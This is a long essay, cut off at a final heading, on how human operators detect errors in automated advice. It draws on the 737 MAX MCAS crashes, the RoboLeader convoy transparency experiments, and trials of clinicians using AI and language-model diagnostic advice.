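Boeing issued a bulletin to pilots on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines in a message on 10 November, after they had asked for more information.

Four months later, the left sensor on Ethiopian flight 302 began to give false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times. Flight data indicate that the pilots used the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. The loads on the tail were too great for the pilots to turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

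Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the crew bears. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The NTSB objected that a bird had probably broken off the sensor's vane, and that it was misleading to say crews lacked documentation when every MAX operator had received it. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB also argued the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. Both the NTSB and French investigators criticised the lack of attention to human factors.

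The NTSB may be right that the procedure would have worked if the crew had carried it out promptly. But this doesn't show that most crews would have done so with the stick shaker active and the instruments disagreeing. The NTSB had found in 2019 that the pilots on all three flights responded differently, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

### What disclosure could and could not have done

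The two crashes do not cleanly show how much it helps to tell pilots about a system. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on 737s, and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. A notice sent to an airline is also a weak way to inform pilots, who may read it once and never practise what it describes.

Knowing about MCAS could help a crew identify the cause sooner, choose the right procedure and tell the mechanics what had happened, but it could not silence the other alarms, give the pilots more time or reduce the force needed to move the controls. Practice in a simulator might help pilots respond faster and be less distracted by the alarms, but the physical forces were mainly a problem for the designers.

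Boeing's case for leaving a background function out of the manual would be persuasive if the function could do little harm, and if its failure looked like one that pilots had trained for and left them enough time to respond. The original MCAS came closer to meeting these conditions than the version Boeing sold, which was stronger and could put the aircraft into a dive. Its failure came with alarms that a runaway stabiliser does not cause, and it stopped and restarted when pilots trimmed against it. Boeing should have reconsidered the omission when it changed the function.

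A short entry on what MCAS moved, when it acted and how to stop it would have added very little to a pilot's reading. It would mainly have threatened Boeing's plan to avoid simulator training, which is a good reason not to let the manufacturer alone decide what operators are told. Disclosing everything would not be sensible, though, and experiments that vary how much is disclosed are better suited to finding out how much operators can use.

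A cockpit display might have helped pilots more than a description of MCAS in the manual. In 2012, Boeing considered a light to show that MCAS had failed to activate. The light would have stayed dark in both crashes, because MCAS did activate, though it should not have. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that pilots needed to see whether MCAS was on, when it engaged, and how it affected the aircraft's trim.

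### The changes

Flightradar24 notes that regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. In the redesign that Boeing announced in 2019, MCAS acts only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to an erroneous reading. Pilots can always overcome its command with the control column. Boeing had already built similar safeguards into an MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

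When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required software that made the AOA Disagree alert work on every aircraft. Boeing added MCAS to the manuals. The FAA approved revised emergency procedures and required MAX pilots to train in a simulator, including on an unwanted MCAS activation.

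## The robot convoy experiments on showing an agent's reasoning

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can vary what operators know while keeping the rest of the task the same. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two such experiments, done for the US Army Research Laboratory. People supervised a simulated military convoy while a software agent, RoboLeader, proposed route changes. Some people saw only the proposal, some also saw the reason for it, and some saw both the reason and how old the agent's information was. In the first experiment, seeing the reason helped people reject bad proposals, but also showing the information's age removed most of that benefit. In the second, neither made much difference.

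### The transparency model

The experiments drew on the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Chen's team worked out what an agent would have to show its operator to support each of the three levels of situation awareness: perception, understanding and anticipation.

Level 1 covers what the agent is trying to do, including its goal, status, progress and proposed action. For a convoy, it might be "heading for checkpoint four, proposing the eastern road".

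Level 2 is the agent's reasoning, including the constraints, risks and trade-offs behind its proposal. For example, the operator might learn that the agent proposed the eastern road because someone has reported a bomb on the western one.

Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen and how sure it is. The operator might see that the detour should take ten extra minutes, that this estimate could be off by five minutes, and that nobody has confirmed there is a bomb.

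An operator does not always need all three. Chen and her colleagues accepted that someone short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely result, according to Bhaskara's 2017 review for Australia's defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*.

The aim is for operators to rely on the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But the model sorts information by subject, not by how useful it is for catching mistakes, so two facts about an agent's reasoning can both belong to Level 2 even if only one would help an operator spot a bad proposal.

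### Supervising the convoy

Sixty people completed each experiment, 20 in each group. Wright and colleagues recruited the participants, whose average age was about 21, through a university in Florida. After an hour and a half of training, each person supervised three missions of about half an hour. The convoy consisted of the operator's own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone.

RoboLeader made six proposals per mission to leave the planned route, of which four were right and two were wrong. Over three missions, each operator judged 12 right proposals and six wrong ones. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as fog, a sniper or a roadside bomb. A commander also sent text messages, some of which reported that a hazard had cleared. If the fog had lifted, for example, the operator was supposed to reject a detour around it.

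The operators also watched camera feeds for threats, answered the commander's questions and ignored messages meant for other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds. Once an operator acknowledged a proposal, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it. This gave them time to decide, but they had to have noticed the commander's earlier message while doing their other tasks.

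Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, a dissertation on the same experiments, gives the wording of RoboLeader's messages. These are examples from the first experiment:

| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| Proposal only | "Change to convoy path recommended" |
| Reason | The same line, then "Activity in area: Dense Fog" and "Recommended action: Reroute to avoid Dense Fog" |
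| Reason and age | The same as the reason group's message, but with "TOR: 1" after the first mention of fog |

"TOR" stood for "time of report", and the 1 meant the agent had received its information an hour earlier. Wright and colleagues added the age to encourage operators to judge the information's quality for themselves.

### What the reason changed

In the first experiment, the map showed no hazards on the alternative route. These were the average results:

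| First experiment | Proposal only | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.15 | 2.65 |
| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Seconds to decide on a wrong proposal | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the agent (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |

People who saw only the agent's proposals caught 46% of the wrong ones, while people who also saw its reasons caught 81%. The false-alarm rate was 7% without the reasons and 9% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Sensitivity (d′), calculated roughly from these group averages, rises from about 1.4 to 2.2, so the reasons made people better at telling wrong proposals from right ones, not just more suspicious.

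This is surprising at first, because the reason contained nothing new. The hazard was already on the map, and every group received the commander's messages. But the reason probably helped operators see what to check. Someone who reads "Dense Fog" may remember that the commander reported the fog lifting ten minutes ago, while someone who sees only a proposed route change first has to find out which hazard it concerns. Wright and colleagues suggest that the reason also gave people the confidence to overrule the agent.

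The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't record what people checked before deciding. Wright and colleagues tracked participants' eyes, but they used the data to estimate mental workload. They counted every acceptance of a wrong proposal as complacent behaviour, although some people may have checked carefully and still made a mistake.

Participants who were unsure may also have accepted wrong proposals out of caution rather than complacency. The experimenters had told them that the alternative route was at least as safe as the planned one, so accepting a wrong proposal meant, at worst, an unnecessary detour, whereas rejecting a right one could send the convoy towards a bomb. The scoring counted both mistakes as equally bad.

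Showing the agent's reason along with its proposal did not significantly change decision times or workload, and people spotted about as many threats on the cameras. They also reported fewer false threats, about 16 on average compared with 21 in the proposal-only group.

Showing the agent's reasoning did not noticeably improve situation awareness either, although according to the model, transparency should improve it. The commander's questions tested whether operators understood why they were on their current route, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly in either experiment. The reasoning may have helped operators make the decision without improving their overall understanding of the situation.

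The reason group judged the agent's proposals best but trusted it least. The gap in trust between this group and the proposal-only group was small enough to be chance, but the gap with the group that also saw the age was not. The reason group also found the system less usable than either other group did. A company that chose between these displays by asking users which they trusted most would have picked the one with the age, although people using that display accepted more than twice as many wrong proposals as the reason group. Lower trust was reasonable because the agent was wrong a third of the time.

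### Why the age may have done harm

Adding the age reduced the share of wrong proposals people caught from 81% to 56%. Wright and colleagues had predicted a decline because they expected the extra information to overload people. But "TOR: 1" is very little to read, and the people who saw it reported slightly less workload than the other groups. They also reported less time pressure and frustration than people who saw the reason alone.

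Ambiguity is a better explanation, and Wright and colleagues favour it in their discussion. They had told participants what the number meant, but not how to use it. Someone who cannot tell whether an hour-old report of fog is out of date may leave the decision to the agent.

The number was also almost useless as evidence of whether a proposal was wrong. In Wright's list, 15 of the 18 messages had a 1, and the other three had a 2 or 3. Six of the 18 proposals were wrong, so between three and six of the 15 marked "1" were wrong. Even an operator who knew the exact pattern would have put the chance of an error between 20% and 40% after seeing a 1, compared with 33% before.

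People may also have taken a low number as a sign that the information was fresh and the proposal therefore sound, which would fit the higher trust in that group. An experiment could test this by varying the age of the reports much more. People should become more suspicious as the reports get older if they had found the low number reassuring, but the size of the number should matter less if they were simply confused.

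The age of the agent's report could have been useful if operators had compared it with the time of the commander's message. For example, if the agent's report of fog is an hour old and the commander reported ten minutes ago that the fog had lifted, the operator should believe the commander. Wright and colleagues did not tell participants to make this comparison.

Six of the 12 participants who judged all 18 proposals correctly had seen the age. The number of wrong proposals accepted varied much more in the group that saw the age than in the reason group, so its average combines excellent and very poor performance. With only 20 people per group, the averages are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for wrong proposals accepted is 1.6 to 3.7 with the age and 0.5 to 1.8 without it.

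### When operators could see both routes

The second experiment used new participants and a fuller map, which showed one hazard on the planned route and two on the alternative. RoboLeader's reasons now covered all three hazards and showed whether the agent had given each a high, medium or low weight. One message listed fog as high, a sniper as medium and a roadblock as low. People in the third group also saw how old each report was. For that message, the reports were one, six and three hours old, respectively.

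| Second experiment | Proposal only | Reasons | Reasons and ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Seconds to decide on a wrong proposal | 11.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Trust in the agent (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

No difference between the groups in this table was statistically significant. Even people who saw only the proposals caught 83% of the wrong ones, up from 46% in the first experiment. This might suggest that the fuller map served the same purpose as the reason.

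However, people also rejected far more of the right proposals. In the proposal-only group, the false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 31%, while sensitivity barely changed, from about 1.4 to 1.5. The fuller map seems to have made people more willing to reject proposals, but not much better at recognising wrong ones. They made slightly more mistakes overall, about 4.8 out of 18 compared with 4.1.

Wright and colleagues offer a plausible cause. Operators were deciding whether to reject a proposed route, and the map showed two hazards on it but only one on the planned route, which gave them more reasons to reject than to accept. The researchers describe the low number of wrong acceptances as "not particularly informative on its own".

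At least two things could explain why the agent's reasons stopped helping. People were already rejecting most wrong proposals, so there was little room for improvement. The messages also listed three hazards instead of one, so operators had to work out which one mattered.

In every message on Wright's list, the agent gave a high weight to the first hazard and a medium or low weight to the other two. It did this whether its proposal was right or wrong, so the pattern of weights could not reveal an error. The agent gave fog a high weight in some messages and a low weight in others, and it did not explain why fog should outweigh a sniper.

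The longest messages may also have distracted operators from the cameras. Those who saw the reasons and ages spotted an average of about 40 threats, against 48 for those who saw only the reasons, although this difference was borderline. Operators with poorer working memory accepted more wrong proposals. Those who scored low on a questionnaire about the tendency to over-rely on automation caught more wrong proposals than high scorers did, but only when the agent gave reasons. Showing reasons may therefore help attentive operators while doing little for those most likely to need help.

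The comparison between the experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each of them. Wright and colleagues changed the map and added the weights at the same time, and they did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. The experiments therefore don't show that reasons are useless whenever people can see the whole task. A cleaner test would keep the messages the same, show equal numbers of hazards on both routes, and vary only whether the operator could see the alternative.

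### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Researchers who study displays use the word "transparent" in two ways. Operators can see *into* automation when the display shows its workings, such as its reasons, the weights it uses and its level of confidence. They can see *through* it when the display shows the task clearly enough for them to judge the task directly. In the 737 MAX, a light showing that MCAS was active would have let pilots see into the automation. Showing the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors next to the stabiliser's position would have let them see through it to the state of the aircraft.

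The argument for seeing through is that an operator who can see the road has evidence that does not depend on the agent, whose explanation may contain the same mistake as its proposal. If RoboLeader has no information that the fog has lifted, its reason will be out of date too. A language model's written reasoning can have the same weakness.

The argument for showing operators an agent's reasoning is that they often can't assess the whole task themselves, which may be why they have an agent. Knowing how the agent works can also show them when to doubt it. Bhaskara describes an example from a 2013 paper by Lyons, in which a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. If someone has tampered with the sensors, a clearer map would not reveal the problem, but an operator who knows that the robot depends on those sensors can take over.

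The convoy experiments give some support both to showing operators the agent's reasoning and to showing them more of the task. Seeing RoboLeader's reason helped operators in the first experiment, but probably because it directed them back to the task, where they had information that the agent had not taken into account. The second map showed operators more of the task, but it made one option look worse by showing more of its hazards. A display of the task can therefore bias a decision just as an explanation can.

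Operators get little from an explanation when they have nothing to check it against, or from a view of the task when they lack the time or skill to interpret it. Many will need a short explanation together with a direct view of the few facts the proposal depends on.

### Other experiments on agent transparency

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested a similar idea with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended one of two plans, and the operator chose between them. The simplest display showed only the plans. A second version added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and suitability for the conditions. A third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

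Bhaskara reports that showing people the agent's reasons raised the share of correct recommendations they accepted from about 76% to 87%. Showing the uncertainty as well raised it only to 89%, a difference too small to count as an improvement. Showing the reasons did not slow people down or add to their workload.

This result is encouraging, and because it concerns correct recommendations, it means that reasons reduced false alarms. In Wright's first convoy experiment, by contrast, the reason reduced the number of wrong proposals that people accepted and had no clear effect on false alarms. Together, the studies suggest that reasons can reduce either kind of mistake, and perhaps that they help most with whichever kind people make more often.

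Mercado's experiment also shows that adding a third layer of information need not be harmful. A statement that the agent is unsure how fog will affect speed is fairly clear, and the operator can take it into account when comparing the plans, whereas it is harder to know what to do with "TOR: 1".

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including Mercado's and Wright's, and found that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance but showing further information had inconsistent effects. In Mercado's experiment, people trusted the agent more only once it showed its uncertainty. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues on a robot that accompanied soldiers, showing reasons increased trust, but showing uncertainty did not. Mercado's participants also found the system more usable when it showed reasons and uncertainty, while participants in a study by Stowers and colleagues found their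 system less usable when it showed uncertainty.

Selkowitz's participants had better situation awareness when they saw the robot's reasons and predictions, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. They may have had trouble with the symbols rather than with the idea of uncertainty or the amount of information. Selkowitz used partly transparent blocks to represent possible outcomes, whereas Mercado used a written statement as well as graphics.

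The tasks differed too. Mercado's participants had to accept or reject a recommendation, while Selkowitz's mainly watched the robot and answered questions about it. A display could help people answer those questions without helping them spot a bad recommendation.

Some of the inconsistency also comes from comparing different things under one name. Bhaskara uses "high transparency" for displays that included the age of a report in Wright's experiment, uncertainty in Mercado's, and predicted outcomes in Selkowitz's. There is no reason to expect these to have the same effect. It would be more useful to ask which fact each display added and whether the operator could use it.

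### Which details help an operator judge a proposal

The experiments support a modest rule of thumb. When the operator has to decide, the agent should show the main fact its proposal depends on, in a form the operator can check against other information. It should leave out details that the operator would not know how to act on. "Dense Fog" met this standard in the first convoy experiment because the operator could compare it with the commander's messages, but the age of the report and the agent's weights did not meet it.

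The rule has had only limited testing. The clearest evidence comes from groups of 20 mostly young people working in a simulator with an agent that was wrong in a third of cases. Many real systems make far fewer mistakes, and people may check those systems less carefully. Experts may also be able to use details that confuse beginners.

A good explanation would not solve the problem of false alarms either. If an agent is wrong in one case out of 100, an operator who performs as well as the reason group in the first experiment would, on average, catch about 0.8 errors per 100 cases but reject about nine correct proposals. If all mistakes count equally, this operator improves on the agent only when the agent is wrong more than about 10% of the time. For people who saw both routes in the second experiment, the agent's error rate would have to be above 25% in all three groups.

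A designer can test a new detail by mixing wrong proposals in with right ones, showing the detail to only half of the operators, and counting how often each group accepts a wrong proposal or rejects a right one. Ratings of trust or usability are a poor substitute, because in the first convoy experiment they were higher for the weaker displays.

A note that the commander had mentioned the same hazard since the agent received its report would be worth testing in RoboLeader. The agent could show this without understanding the commander's message, and the operator would know which message to reread.

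## Clinicians working with AI advice and explanations

In experiments, doctors often miss bad advice from AI, even though their years of practice at the decisions involved should make them better at noticing it than the novices who supervised the simulated convoy. Yet in the largest completed trial of AI in breast screening, radiologists who used it found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Both results can be true because a tool that is usually right may do more good with its correct advice than harm with its mistakes.

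### Wrong advice on scans

The best-known experiment dates from 2023. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. In fact the experimenters had chosen the ratings. The first ten were all correct, to build up confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

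| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so the gap includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. The imaginary system also made far more errors than clinical systems do, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Radiologists might still do no better in a clinic, because people tend to watch automation less closely when it seldom fails.

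*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a study in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. Some marks pointed to an aneurysm that did not exist. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable 63% of the time on their own, but only 23% when they saw the false mark. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that long experience protects readers from being misled by false marks.

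Doctors can also miss a disease because the software did not mark it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result matches the errors of omission that pilots made in flight simulators.

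Physicians also defer to advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. A hospital that replaced the software with a colleague's opinion could still have doctors who follow bad advice.

### Advice from language models

Unlike image-reading software, which usually points to a place on a scan, a language model can propose a diagnosis and argue for it. In an early randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped 50 physicians work through difficult written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

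The physicians could consult a source that far outperformed them, but they gained little from it. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, and physicians would lose more by dismissing good advice from a stronger one.

Physicians can also make the opposite mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, and the other received versions with deliberate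 errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since only half of the second group's cases contained a planted error, the loss on the half with errors was probably larger than these averages suggest. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

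The course did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show how much the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so it could not establish whether flawed advice was worse than none. On that point, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without advice.

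*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, Google's medical language model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of its hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall.

The kind of error may explain much of the contrast with the trial in Pakistan. The cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild. In some, AMIE had assumed the patient's sex, and in one it had reported a feature of the heart that the scan report did not state. A doctor can check such statements against the patient's file in seconds, but has to reason through the case again to check a diagnosis, because the file doesn't give the correct one. The 6.5% figure also comes from the cardiologists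 themselves, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

Synergy, the most demanding of the standards that Gaube and colleagues describe, seems to be uncommon. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something.

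An invented example shows why. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases and an AI in 85, and both are right in 68. Only the AI is right in 17 cases, only the doctor in 7, and neither in 8. In the 24 cases where just one of them is right, the doctor has to choose between the two answers. A doctor who always chose correctly would get 92 cases right. But if the doctor chooses correctly in two thirds of the 24, the pair gets 84 right, one fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the doctor has to choose correctly in more than 17 of the 24.

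That is difficult because the AI is right in most disagreements, but the doctor's own reasoning favours the other answer. If the doctor is more accurate than the AI, keeping the original answer by default already scores higher than following the AI. The doctor can then limit changes to cases where the AI points out something the doctor can confirm, such as a small shadow at the edge of an image.

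A doctor and an AI also have little to gain from working together if both make the same mistakes. Many vignette experiments give both the same information, which may underestimate what doctors could contribute in a clinic, where they can examine the patient.

The clinical evidence fits the general pattern. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding does not by itself justify removing physicians, because someone still has to handle cases the software was not designed for, and patients may care more about whether the pair improves on existing care than whether it outperforms AI alone.

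### The Swedish screening trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme in 2021 and 2022 to AI-supported reading or to standard care, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

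The AI-supported group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The final results came in January 2026 from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening examination that did not find them and before the next one is due:

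| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The hit rate rose while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, so AI-supported screening was better at telling cancer from healthy tissue and did not just lower the threshold for recalling women for tests. The difference in interval cancers, 82 against 93, could be chance. But the trial achieved its main purpose of ruling out a rise of more than 20%, because the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

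MASAI is therefore a reason to give the eye-tracking experiment less weight. If AI had made radiologists overlook unmarked cancers nearly as often as in that experiment, and nothing had made up for it, interval cancers should have risen. Some radiologists may still have missed unmarked cancers, but the AI's extra detections may have outweighed those misses. The trial compared two whole screening procedures and did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI.

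The trial also does not show how much the extra detections helped patients. AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within the two years of follow-up. Finding a dangerous cancer earlier is valuable, but some tumours would never have caused harm, and finding those (overdiagnosis) can lead to unnecessary treatment. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

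A larger trial has begun in Britain, where two specialists also read each mammogram. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (2026) says nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years. The trial will test whether one specialist with AI is enough for most images.

### What an explanation adds

Designers often hope that explanations will expose bad advice, because a wrong answer should come with a visibly wrong reason. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the AI advice came from a model with a systematic fault, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the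 model had relied on. When the model was faulty, the map highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with the heat map. Advice from the faulty model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with the heat map, even though the maps contained evidence of the fault. The difference between those two losses could be due to chance.

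Neurosurgeons also gained little from such images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% of the time with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

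A written argument gives the doctor more to assess than a coloured patch does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups that each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a single diagnosis.

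Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's written reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their data only partly support this. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not, so a radiologist who copied its answers would have scored five percentage points higher with the reasoning. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. But the reasoning had no significant effect on cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

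When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the brief output, so the reasoning does not seem to have made them better at rejecting errors. With the list of five diagnoses, they chose the first entry 80% of the time when both it and the explanation were wrong. Doctors make such lists to keep an open mind, so a list from a machine may look as if somebody has already considered the alternatives.

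An explanation can make people more likely to accept advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, because they judge the explanation partly by whether it is coherent. A language model can write a coherent case for a wrong diagnosis by citing real symptoms and leaving out the one that doesn't fit. To find the omission, the doctor has to go back to the patient's history and consider which other diseases would explain it, which is most of the work of diagnosing the patient unaided. A busy doctor may skip that work and treat a detailed argument as a sign that the advice is sound.

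Explanations help when checking them takes less effort than redoing the task. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarises a Stanford analysis that reached this conclusion and adds that people also need a reason to look closely. In the Stanford experiments, published by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Checking a path drawn through a large maze is much easier than solving the maze, and such explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard. They made little difference in a simple maze, because finding the exit was already easy.

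Sánchez suggests that the time it takes to check AI advice may also explain why AI has done better in cancer screening than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in a moment, but an argument for a rare disease takes much longer to assess. No trial has tested this directly, and screening and diagnosis differ in other ways. Radiologists must also still search the whole image to find cancers the AI hasn't marked.

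A hospital can also signal to doctors when to check an AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

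Unlike an ordinary explanation, the traffic light came from outside the model that gave the advice. It showed physicians where to focus their effort, much as the words "Dense Fog" showed convoy operators which message to recall. But it may work less well on natural errors than on ones inserted by researchers. Other models can probably spot an inserted error, but models with similar training may share a natural one. A green light could then make physicians more confident in the error. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped.

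### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach is to ask clinicians for their own judgement before they see the AI's. They then have to look at the evidence themselves, and they can't mistake the AI's answer for their own first impression.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Some recorded provisional findings before they saw the AI's, while others saw the AI's findings from the start. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated its advice as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

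Judging first seems to have made the radiologists more reluctant to accept advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They may have wanted to defend the answer they had already committed to. Such reluctance is useful if the AI is less accurate than the clinician, but harmful if the AI is more accurate. The study had only 19 participants, who read images of animals, so it cannot establish whether the same happens in hospitals.

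Zana Buçinca and colleagues got a more favourable result outside medicine in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose healthier meal ingredients with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, and others had to wait for it or request it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply showing an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

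Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's advice takes time, which may rule it out where the AI is meant to cut the workload. Even if it doesn't improve decisions, it lets a hospital count how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one and a wrong answer to a right one, provided the software stores the first answer. Without a first answer, nobody can tell whether a doctor who agreed with the AI followed its advice or reached the same conclusion independently.

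### Working without the AI afterwards

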